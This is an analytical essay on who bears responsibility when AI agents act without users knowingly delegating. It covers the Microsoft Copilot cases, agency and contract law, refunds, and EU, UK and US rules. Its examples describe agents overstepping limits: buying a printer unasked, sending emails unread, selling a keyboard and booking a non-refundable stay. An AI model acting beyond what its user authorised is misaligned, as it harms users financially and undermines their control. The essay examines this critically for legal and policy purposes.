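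A case in Australia concerns Copilot. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added it to the Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365 there and announced that prices would rise at each customer's next renewal. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. About 2.7 million customers had automatic renewal turned on, so they would get Copilot and pay more unless they acted.

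Customers could keep their old plan, without Copilot and at the old price, by switching to a version called "Classic". Microsoft announced the changes in a blog post and two emails, none of which mentioned Classic. To find it, a customer had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page, according to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365* by the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator.

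The ACCC sued Microsoft in October 2025. Its *Concise Statement* (2025) alleges that Microsoft gave customers three false impressions: that they had to accept Copilot, that they had to pay more, and that their only alternative was to cancel. The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft hid Classic to increase the uptake of a product it knew many consumers were sceptical about.

Ten days later Microsoft apologised, saying it "could have communicated more clearly" about an alternative, as Cyber Daily's *We’re sorry! Microsoft apologises to Australian Microsoft 365 subscribers* reported. Customers who switched back by the end of 2025 could get refunds on payments made after 30 November 2024, according to InDaily's *Microsoft apologises, offers refunds to nearly 3 million Aussies* (2025).

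Microsoft is nevertheless defending the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, reports that Microsoft admits the emails and the blog post left out Classic. Microsoft argues that Classic was a temporary offer for people who were about to leave, and a worse product because it would receive no further AI updates. It also points out that the emails told customers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions, and that another blog post, in January 2025, mentioned Classic.

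The argument with the widest consequences is that constant innovation is "the essence of a subscription software model". If subscribers accept in advance that their software will change, a company could argue that they also accept that the software may start to act. Maddocks thinks this explains why Microsoft added Copilot but not why its emails left out the cheaper plan, and expects Microsoft to struggle in court. That seems right, and it means the court could rule against Microsoft over the emails without deciding whether a subscription gives a company permission to add an agent.

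The court has not yet ruled. The maximum penalty for each breach is the largest of A$50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained or, if the court can't work out the benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover for the period. The ACCC also wants compensation for customers. A customer who overpaid on an annual plan lost only A$40 or A$50 a year, but if all 2.7 million had overpaid for one year, the total would be between A$108 million and A$135 million. The actual total would be lower because some customers wanted Copilot.

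Two European regulators opened investigations into the same change in the summer of 2026. In the UK, an annual Microsoft 365 Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is examining whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading. It has made no finding and expects to give an update by the end of the year (CMA, 2026, *Microsoft*).

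Italy's investigation comes closest to unknowing delegation. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) suspects that Microsoft did not make it clear enough that the subscription now included Copilot at all. Microsoft also appears to have moved customers to the more expensive plan unless they withdrew. The authority thinks the way Microsoft communicated the change may have been an "aggressive" practice that unduly restricted customers' freedom to choose.

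The price rise has made all three cases easier to bring, because a regulator can compare two prices and calculate a loss. Microsoft charged nothing extra when it let Copilot edit documents by default in April 2026, so a customer who would have refused that change has no overpayment to recover.

### Principles and their limits

Most of the American cases ended in settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them. Several were about data or charges, and the software did not choose its own steps in any of the cases.

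| Principle | Case | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate details in a licence do not make up for a misleading short description | Sears, 2009 | Settlement. The software only collected data |
| A default can be unfair even without a false statement | FrostWire, 2011 | Settlement. The app treated every user's files in the same way |
| A company must respect a refusal and keep its promises about data it already holds | Google Buzz, 2011 | Settlement. It covers privacy and the sharing of data, not actions in general |
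| Approving one charge does not approve later charges that the company has not explained | Apple, 2014, and the 2016 ruling against Amazon | Both concerned money, and the losses were easy to count |
| Permission to send one message may not cover the next | LinkedIn, 2014 | An early ruling, followed by a settlement. The messages advertised LinkedIn |
| A company needs clear consent before it enrols someone in a paid subscription | Amazon Prime, 2025 | Settlement under a law on subscriptions that renew automatically. It does not cover free features |
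| A company that sets out customers' options should not leave out the one without AI | Microsoft in Australia | Undecided. The case is about what Microsoft told customers and charged them, not what Copilot did |

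## Who answers for what the agent did?

A regulator can penalise a company for misleading its customers without deciding who pays for a particular mistake. When one person acts for another, courts usually decide who is responsible by asking what authority the second person gave the first, or appeared to give. This approach works poorly when someone delegates without realising that she has given any authority.

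Suppose Tom, who lives in Ohio, also has a shopping app that lists goods from many independent sellers. For years he has typed requests such as "printer under $500" and received a list. After an update, the same request makes the app's assistant choose a printer, order it from one seller for $480 and charge the credit card he stored two years ago. Tom already has a printer and was only curious about prices. He learns about the order from a shipping email.

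The seller accepts returns but keeps 15% of the price, or $72, and posting the printer back costs another $25. If the purchase binds Tom, returning the printer costs him $97. If it does not, he should get all $480 back, and someone else has to pay for the mistake.

### Authority that nobody knowingly gave

Agency law covers people who act for others, called agents, and the people who authorize them, called principals. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) explains that these rules spare outsiders from working out who is ultimately responsible each time they do business.

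An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes, from the principal's words and conduct, that the principal wants done. This authority can be implied. An office manager told to keep the kitchen stocked, for example, may buy coffee without a specific instruction. If Tom had said "printer under $500" to a human assistant who had brought him lists for years, the assistant would have had no good reason to buy anything. The update had much the same effect as replacing that assistant with a temp, who might have taken the same words as an order on his first morning.

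Apparent authority depends on what the principal leads the outsider to believe. A company that dismisses its buyer without telling its suppliers may have to pay for what he orders the next day. Tom told the printer's seller nothing, and the seller got his name, address and card details from the app. The seller could argue that Tom put the app in a position to place orders by storing his card there. Tom could reply that he stored it to save typing on his own purchases, and either argument could succeed.

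Matt Robb, whose AI agent Muse sold his keyboard, would have more difficulty. Muse's messages came from Robb's Marketplace account, and he had given it standing permission to send them. The buyer, Usman, could reasonably believe that whoever accepted his offer had the right to do so. Usman may have had a contract for the keyboard, regardless of what Robb thought he had allowed.

A principal ratifies an act he did not authorise if he accepts it afterwards, knowing the important facts. Tom has not ratified the purchase if he unpacks the printer believing that his wife ordered it, but he probably has if he knows what happened and still sets it up and uses it. Silence can also count as ratification if it lasts long enough for the seller to assume that he is content. Tom should therefore tell the seller promptly that he did not want the printer, and leave it in the box.

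Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, expects courts to ask about all three when an AI agent makes a purchase. It also thinks autonomous software does not fit neatly into any existing legal framework, so nobody can be sure how the courts will answer.

### Why software is not an agent in law

In law, an agent has to be a person or an organisation. Agents owe duties to their principals, and anyone they wrong can sue them. Software cannot owe duties or be sued. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a case-law summary that US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, takes the same position in the guide to its model law on automated contracting. UNCITRAL also avoided calling an automated system's output a "decision", so as not to imply that the system has a will.

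This may leave Tom worse off than if a human assistant had bought the printer. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the principal can argue that the act was unauthorised. An agent who claims authority they lack generally has to compensate the outsider, and one who binds the principal by disobeying instructions may have to compensate the principal. But people are normally responsible for what their tools do. If the AI agent counts as Tom's tool, he has less room to argue that it exceeded its authority, and he can't recover the money from it.

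Calling software a tool also leaves open whose tool it is. The app's provider wrote the assistant, runs it and decided it should start buying things, while Tom typed five words or fewer into it. Under American statutes written for much simpler software, who is responsible depends on whether a court regards the provider or Tom as the user.

### The American rules on electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute that makes electronic contracts enforceable. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted it. UETA defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include anything from an automatic reordering system to Tom's assistant. The drafters' notes describe such an agent as the tool of the person who uses it. The drafters also foresaw that software might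 one day learn from experience, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

Section 14 of the Act deals with contracts that software makes. Minnesota's version, *Automated Transactions*, lets the electronic agents of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". If the assistant was Tom's electronic agent and the checkout was the seller's, they could form a contract even if Tom did not know what the assistant was doing.

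The next paragraph of section 14 covers a person who deals with someone else's electronic agent. Its main example is a person who does something she is free to refuse, and who knows or has reason to know that it will complete the transaction. Someone who presses "Place order" on a website has reason to know this, but Tom had none, because he typed the same words he had always typed. If a court decides that the assistant was the provider's and that Tom was dealing with it, his ignorance becomes a good argument that he agreed to nothing.

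Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act, which anyone may prove in any way. According to the drafters' notes, a person's acts include those of her electronic agent. This is circular in Tom's case, because the order is his if the assistant was his electronic agent when it placed the order, and that is the point in dispute.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has the same gap. It prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not explain what makes an action attributable, so courts have to fall back on state law and on the ideas of authority that fit Tom's case so badly. Both statutes do settle the narrower point that Tom cannot escape the contract merely by pointing out that no human placed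 the order.

### An error rule for the other side

Section 10 of UETA lets a person undo the effect of an error she made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly notify the other side, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have used or benefited from it. The other side cannot remove this right in its terms.

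*From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the rule as letting individuals avoid transactions that shopping agents made without offering an opportunity for correction. The wording of section 10 is narrower. It covers only errors that individuals make themselves while dealing with someone else's software.

Suppose Usman had meant to offer $60 for the keyboard but typed $600, and Muse, Robb's electronic agent, had accepted at once. Section 10 would release Usman if Muse gave him no chance to correct the mistake. Now suppose Muse had mistakenly agreed to sell a $600 keyboard for $60. Section 10 would not help Robb, because software acting for him, not an individual, made the error.

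The same is true of Tom if the assistant was his. The assistant, not Tom, dealt with the seller's checkout. He would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is difficult when only one party was mistaken. Broadly, he would have to show that the risk of the mistake was not his to bear, and either that the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An ordinary order for one printer gives a seller no reason to suspect a mistake.

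Tom would have a stronger case if the app's provider had sold the printer itself. He would then have dealt directly with the seller's software, misunderstood the effect of the words he typed, and had no screen where he could correct the mistake. A court could still say that he typed what he meant to type, but he could at least argue that section 10 applies. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that shopping agents commonly use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size, partly because of this rule.

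### What the card issuer has to refund

Tom could also ask his card issuer to reverse the payment. US law limits what customers lose through unauthorised payments, but it defines "unauthorised" differently for credit and debit cards.

| | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| When a payment is unauthorised | Another person made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | Another person made it without actual authority, and the customer got no benefit |
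| If the customer gave that person the card or its details | No separate rule, but it may suggest authority | Generally counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments |
| The most a customer can lose | $50 | $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss, and up to $500 after that. She can lose more if she fails to report a payment within 60 days of the statement |

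Both definitions require another person to have made the payment. The assistant isn't a person, so the candidate is the company that runs it. Tom stored his credit card with that company so it could charge him for purchases, and the issuer will probably argue that this gave the company at least apparent authority. Tom will answer that he authorised charges only for things he chose to buy. If he wins, he can lose no more than $50 of the $480, and many issuers waive even that.

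With a debit card, apparent authority would not count against him, but his claim would probably still fail. He gave the app his card details, so he would run into the rule about people to whom a customer has given access to the account. That rule makes sense when someone lends a card to a nephew, but it works badly when a company holds millions of cards for one purpose and then starts using them for another.

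Credit card customers can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept, whether or not the agent had authority, so Tom would do well to refuse the parcel at the door. The issuer must investigate if he writes within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and he can withhold the disputed $480 in the meantime. If the issuer sides with him, it will normally take the money back from the seller. The issuer's decision does not settle whether there was a contract, so the seller could still sue Tom for its $72 fee, though few would bother.

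None of these rules helps with the most common small harms, such as an email the user would have worded differently, because those harms involve no payment.

### Fourteen days in the European Union

Suppose Tom lives in Lyon and the printer costs €480. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases from a business within 14 days of delivery, without giving a reason. The seller must then refund the price and the standard delivery charge. Tom pays the €25 return postage unless the seller agreed to pay it or failed to tell him that he would have to. If the assistant also bought an extended warranty from the same seller, withdrawing from the printer purchase ends the warranty contract too.

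This is much better than losing $97, as he would in Ohio, and he doesn't have to prove anything about authority. The right was designed for people who could not examine goods before buying them, but it works equally well for people who did not know they were buying. But it doesn't cover a hotel room for particular dates, so it would not have helped the Meta employee who reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay. It also doesn't cover purchases from private individuals, which rules out most of Facebook Marketplace.

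Tom may not need to withdraw at all. Under the same directive, an online seller must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay, usually by pressing a button labelled to that effect. Otherwise, the order does not bind the consumer. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds it unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement for a person or the person must confirm separately. Some agents have no button to press because they send orders directly from one computer system to another. Busch, a law professor who helped draft the European Law Institute's rules on digital assistants, asks whether sellers should have to offer an equivalent way for software to withdraw from an order.

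If courts require a human acknowledgement, the order does not bind Tom and he gets his money back. But people who deliberately asked an agent to buy something could then back out too, and sellers might refuse to deal with agents. If courts accept the agent's acknowledgement, buyers can be bound without seeing the button that warns them they are about to pay. A sensible court might accept it only when the buyer had knowingly authorised the agent to make purchases, but the seller would then need a way to check this. Busch concludes more generally that EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on how the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader should share the risk of unexpected actions.

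### What the provider owes

The app's provider caused the purchase, in the ordinary sense, by choosing to let the assistant buy things without asking first. But the seller has Tom's money, and the dispute over authority is between the seller and Tom. One of them would need a separate claim against the provider to bring it in.

Tom could argue that the provider broke its contract with him, misled him about what the assistant did, or was careless in releasing the update. The provider would point to its terms, since companies often make users responsible for whatever an agent does. But the Future of Privacy Forum reports a view that courts may find a term unconscionable if it puts all the responsibility on the user. Under the EU's *Unfair Contract Terms Directive (UCTD)*, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, though the rest of the contract normally stays in force. A company's terms also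 may not protect it from claims by people who never accepted them, because, as Frankfurt Kurnit points out, contracts cannot eliminate the basic duties of care owed to third parties. A clause between Robb and Meta would not in itself prevent Usman from claiming for his wasted journey, although he would still have to show that Meta had broken a legal duty.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known case about a company that tried to deny responsibility for its own software. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site had the correct policy, which did not allow the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including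 the chatbot.

In February 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another.

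*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* treats a case like this as a sign that companies may be liable for what their AI agents do. According to Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert*, the UK's competition regulator also applies consumer law to retailers' agents. But Moffatt's case was easier than Tom's. The chatbot gave false information, it clearly worked for Air Canada, and Moffatt relied on what it told him. Tom's assistant told him nothing false before it acted, and the provider would say it was working for Tom. The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, so it is useful mainly for its reasoning that a company cannot treat the software it uses to deal with customers as a separate party.

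California has made part of that reasoning law. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The provider of Tom's app could not argue in a Californian court that the assistant bought the printer on its own initiative. It could still argue that it did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that Tom was partly at fault. If the seller sued a Californian user for the restocking fee, she could not use the autonomy defence either, and would have to argue instead that she never authorised the purchase.

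### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems and cloud software, as a product. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

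A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect comes from an update under its control. An update that substantially modifies an older product can bring that product under the new rules. Giving an app that used to make suggestions the power to act might count as such a modification, especially if it creates risks that the manufacturer did not originally assess. Claimants may also get help with proof when the technology is so complex that proving the defect or its consequences would be excessively difficult. Manufacturers cannot use their terms to exclude this liability.

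These provisions seem well suited to unannounced agentic features, but the directive covers few of the losses those features are likely to cause. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A family can therefore claim if an assistant deletes their photographs while tidying a folder, provided that they can't simply restore the pictures from a free backup. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as the price of a €480 printer the assistant buys or the loss of a customer because of a badly worded email.

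Frankfurt Kurnit expects some claimants in the United States to argue that an AI agent is a defective product, or that the company failed to warn them about its risks. Failure to warn is the better argument for Tom, since the assistant worked as its provider intended. But US product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, which fall under contract law, so he is unlikely to recover $97 this way.

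### Two sets of model rules

Legal experts have drafted two sets of rules for cases like the printer. Neither binds anyone unless a legislature adopts it or the parties write similar terms into a contract.

Under UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, a contract is not invalid just because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree in advance to whom an automated system's output will be attributed. Otherwise, Article 7 attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide to the law, this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not be aware of each operation, and cannot avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected.

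Tom could argue that he used the assistant to look at printers, not to buy one. Several of the guide's factors favour attributing the order to the provider, because it deployed the assistant, controlled its settings and may have earned a commission. But that would make the provider the buyer of a printer addressed to Tom. A court would more likely attribute the order to Tom and consider his surprise separately.

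UNCITRAL offers countries an optional Article 8 for such cases. Under it, the seller may not rely on the order if Tom could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that he did not expect it. Tom meets the first condition fairly easily. According to the guide, information available to him about how the system worked may be relevant, although he might not readily have understood it. A line in the release notes would therefore not necessarily defeat his argument, but a clear sentence above the search box probably would. He fails the second condition, however, because the seller saw an ordinary order, so the contract would stand.

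The model law does not say what Tom can then recover from the system's provider. It deliberately does not affect any claim against the provider, and consumer protection laws still apply. It was written mainly with trade in mind, where a business that automates its purchasing can be expected to know that it has done so.

The European Law Institute, a non-profit that drafts proposals for legal reform, wrote its model rules on digital assistants for consumers. Its fellows adopted the rules on 15 April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The 25 articles cover the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier, the contracts she makes through the assistant, and a supplier's liability to third parties.

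According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires suppliers to have the consumer confirm a contract, give her a chance to object, or let her opt out entirely. The app did none of these things for Tom. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own when they depart from reasonable expectations. Someone who has received lists from the app for years does not reasonably expect it to make a purchase, so the order would probably not count as Tom's. He would return the printer and recover the $480, and the seller would have to seek its costs from the provider.

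The two sets of rules give the same result in easier cases. The table compares three versions of the purchase, assuming the country has adopted UNCITRAL's optional article. In the third, the assistant orders 48 printers for $23,040.

| What happened | UNCITRAL model law | European Law Institute rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tom expected a list, and the assistant bought one printer | The contract probably stands, because the seller had no reason to suspect anything | Probably no contract |
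| Tom had turned on automatic buying, and the assistant bought one printer | The contract stands | The contract stands if Tom had his chance to confirm or object |
| Tom had turned on automatic buying for one printer, and the assistant bought 48 | Probably no contract, because the seller should have wondered why a home needs 48 printers | Probably no contract |

They differ when the user is surprised and the seller is not, which is what unknowing delegation usually looks like from outside.

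Lawyers have not agreed on what "unexpected" means. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for contracts between businesses, offers three definitions. An outcome can be unexpected because it falls outside what the contract allows the system to do, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it departs from the settings or objectives that the user chose. The third definition would work against Tom. His only setting was "under $500" and the printer cost $480, so the purchase would not count as unexpected, even though he never knew there was anything to limit.

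### Who should bear the loss?

One reason to make the user pay is to protect the seller, who received a normal order and posted a printer. If customers could undo any order by saying that their software had surprised them, sellers would have to doubt every order from an agent, and some customers would falsely claim surprise when they found a cheaper printer. At the European Law Institute's webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised the question of fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. UNCITRAL's guide similarly starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces.

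This principle is convincing for someone who has chosen to use such a system. A business that lets software buy its stock can test the software, set limits and decide whether the savings justify the risk. Tom made no such choice. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes a related objection from the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. That goes too far as a general rule, since people often give vague instructions to human buyers and still have to pay. The objection is much stronger when the person did not know that the words were an instruction to buy.

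Placing the loss on the seller would not help much. Sellers can offer free returns, and many do, but they cannot redesign someone else's app. They could require a human customer to confirm an agent's order before accepting it, which would protect people like Tom but slow down every customer who had knowingly authorised the purchase. Card issuers are even less able to prevent the mistake. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes a technical alternative that lets outsiders verify what authority a person has delegated. Sellers would then rely less on whether an agent appears to be authorised, but the record would help Tom only if it reflected something he had knowingly agreed to.

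The provider is better placed than any of them to prevent the loss. It decides when an update goes out, what the notice contains and whether the assistant asks before paying. It can also see how many customers return what the assistant bought, while each customer sees only her own purchase. Participants in the institute's webinar discussed the idea that suppliers are best able to avoid the risk.

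Making the provider liable for orders the customer didn't expect need not cost it much. If the assistant places a million orders, one in a thousand surprises the customer, and each surprise costs $97 to put right, the provider would pay $97,000, or just under 10 cents an order. If one in 50 were a surprise, it would pay $1.94 an order and have a strong reason to add a confirmation prompt. When customers bear these losses, few will fight over $97, so the provider saves the money and may not find out that anything is wrong.

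Tang and Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads the European Commission's unit for digital transition in justice, warned that heavy obligations on suppliers could discourage innovation. The concern is reasonable for small developers, who cannot spread their losses over many orders. It also applies to people who would rather have a fast assistant that makes occasional mistakes than confirm everything. If providers had to pay for every disappointing purchase, they might stop offering automatic buying, or charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones.

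A narrower rule would avoid most of this. The provider would bear the loss if its assistant bought something before the customer had knowingly turned on buying. Once she had turned it on and set a limit, she would answer for purchases within that limit, even ones she regretted. The provider would have to keep a record of her choice, which is easy if it asked her, but a company that turned buying on through an update would have no choice of hers to record. The Future of Privacy Forum already suggests keeping logs, partly to help companies show that a user authorised an agent.

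Under this rule, the seller could keep its $72 in Tom's case, and the provider would refund Tom the $97 that the return cost him. If Tom had turned on automatic buying with a $500 limit and then returned the printer because he disliked its colour, he would pay the $97 himself.

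## Would labels on agents help, and what have regulators proposed?

Making the provider pay for a surprise purchase helps Tom only after the assistant has bought the printer, whereas a label might have prevented the purchase. An agent label is a notice that a feature, or the other party to a conversation or sale, is an AI agent, ideally with a description of what the agent may do. Several governments have made rules about such notices, but most protect people who deal with someone else's AI, so few would have helped Tom.

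### Labels for users, third parties and machines

Agent labels can have three kinds of reader, who need different information:

- **The user** needs to know that a feature will act for her, and how far it may go. Tom's shopping app needed this kind of label above the search box.
- **A third party** needs to know that she is dealing with an AI. When Tom's mail program accepted Dana's meeting, a line under the reply could have said that the program had sent it without Tom reading it.
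- **A website or payment system** needs an identity that it can check automatically, such as a signed code showing which company runs the agent and whom the agent is acting for.

When users don't know they are delegating, they are the ones who mainly need a label, though a label for third parties can still help by accident. If Dana had seen that line, she might have written back to ask whether Tom really meant to come, and he would have discovered what his mail program could do. But he would have learned it only after the fact, and only because Dana asked.

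### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The most important binding rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. A company that provides an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that those people know they are interacting with AI. It must make this clear by the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving older systems more time to meet the article's separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but it did not propose delaying the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI.

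Article 50 does little to help Tom. He has known for two years that the box in his mail program uses AI, and his first interaction with it is long past. The update that lets the AI send his replies changes neither fact, so the company can comply with this duty without telling him about the new ability.

Dana has a better argument, though not a certain one. The program reads her messages and answers them, which looks like direct interaction. Its provider could reply that Tom is corresponding with her and the program is only his writing tool. That fairly describes software that drafts emails, but not software that sends them before Tom has read them. If Dana is right, the duty falls on the provider, which cannot leave it to Tom to add a line to his emails.

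The planned Digital Fairness Act could do more for users, because the Commission wants it to address manipulative design. The Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025 on topics such as addictive features, influencer marketing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so the Act will not protect anyone for some time. A rule against misleading design might cover a familiar button that is given new abilities without users being clearly told, but only if lawmakers write it broadly enough.

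### Singapore and the United States

Singapore has come closer to a label for users. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under it, organisations should limit an agent's powers in advance, keep humans accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly, which includes telling them what the agent can do and which data it can use. The framework also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. These are sensible answers to the problem of scope, but the framework is voluntary.

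American states have mostly passed laws about conversations with bots. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Maine passed a similar law in 2025 that requires a notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise mistake a commercial chatbot for a human. Neither law would have required Tom's shopping app to disclose that it had started making purchases.

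A draft federal bill from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) takes another approach. It would require an agent with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the client's interests first. According to Nair (2026), in *Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act*, the draft would also create a legal category of "Custodial User Agents" and a registry run by the Federal Trade Commission.

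A duty of loyalty deals with conflicts of interest that even an accurate label can leave out, such as whether a shopping assistant favours sellers who pay its provider. The law professor Ellen Goodman warns that agents could let online platforms control what people do, as recommendation algorithms let them control what people see. But Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, also thinks that truly independent agents could help people get past manipulative designs.

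Warner's office presents the bill partly as a way for start-ups to compete with the biggest technology companies, so it is unclear how much it would affect a feature that a large company adds to its own app. In the summer of 2026, the bill was still a discussion draft with no legal force.

### What British regulators expect

British regulators have concentrated on explaining how existing law applies to agents. On 9 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* for businesses that use agents to deal with customers, for example to process refunds. A business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. The CMA advises businesses to test their agents before using them, have people check the results regularly and correct problems quickly.

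The guidance is less absolute about labels. Businesses should "consider" whether they need one to avoid misleading customers into thinking a real person is providing the service. If knowing about the AI might affect people's decisions, the business should tell them. The guidance adds no new duties, but a business that breaks the consumer law behind it could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

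This is again mainly a label for people on the other side of a transaction. But the CMA also says that being open about agents is a good idea "especially if it might be a surprise", and that businesses should give consumers the information they need to make informed decisions. Tom could reasonably rely on that principle, because a search box that starts buying printers is a surprise, although the guidance has no example of an existing product gaining the power to act.

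Later that month, a paper on the future of agents from the DRCF, the regulators' joint forum, came closer to Tom's problem. It said that businesses should help consumers "fully understand what they have consented to or delegated" and called for clear thresholds at which an agent must ask for human approval. It also warned that an agent might compare products, accept a seller's terms and pay almost simultaneously, too fast for the user to follow. The paper was meant to start a discussion and does not represent the regulators' policy.

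Companies have asked for rules based on outcomes and tied to levels of autonomy, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Such rules could suit familiar software well. If stricter duties began when an assistant became an operator, a company would have to meet them as soon as its email drafting tool started sending messages, even if the tool looked the same.

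In January the ICO, the data protection regulator, stated that organisations remain responsible for the agentic AI they "develop, deploy or integrate". That includes a company that integrates another firm's agent into its mail program.

On 8 October the ICO published a 37-page call for evidence, described by Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. It covers six themes:

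- data security
- transparency
- accountability
- automated decisions
- fairness and the limits on using data for new purposes
- the legal basis for using personal data

For each theme, the ICO describes the difficulty, explains what it currently expects and asks for evidence of how organisations handle it. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* that the questions also cover identities for agents and logs that reveal tampering.

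The call for evidence closed on 20 November and creates no duties. The answers will help shape a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. In the meantime, companies remain responsible for compliance. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ICO had already questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent agent tests and launches.

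### The letter to ministers

By late October the regulators were preparing for agents aimed directly at the public. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, set out how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter about these products to the Chancellor and three other ministers. The letter came from the CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, and the communications regulator Ofcom.

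In the letter, which Loosemore (2026) quotes in *Latest Agentic Score*, the regulators complained that companies' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore, who writes about digital government, thinks ministers have also been too quiet. He wants them to decide how agents may use public services before technology companies settle the matter in practice. That seems right, because an agent that files a wrong benefits claim in someone's name could harm that person far more than one that buys a printer.

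KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on two published summaries of the letter. Companies must assess the risks before launch, including the risk that an agent shares personal data in ways its user would not expect. They must also leave users in control and make sure users clearly understand the risks specific to agents.

KBY Technologies says companies must also assess later changes to a product against the same requirements. This may be the most valuable point for users of familiar software. But the letter is about personal agents such as Muse and contains no new rules. It is unclear whether the regulators would treat a new default in a word processor the same way.

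### Muse arrives in Britain

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, after talks with the CMA led it to make its terms fairer. The talks continue, and the CMA plans to check how Muse is presented to users and how it works in practice. The CMA also expects suppliers to let people control an agent easily and to explain how each choice will affect what the agent does. This comes close to requiring that users be aware of the scope of what they delegate. It would count against a button like "Allow Always" if the button did not make clear that the agent might give out the user's address.

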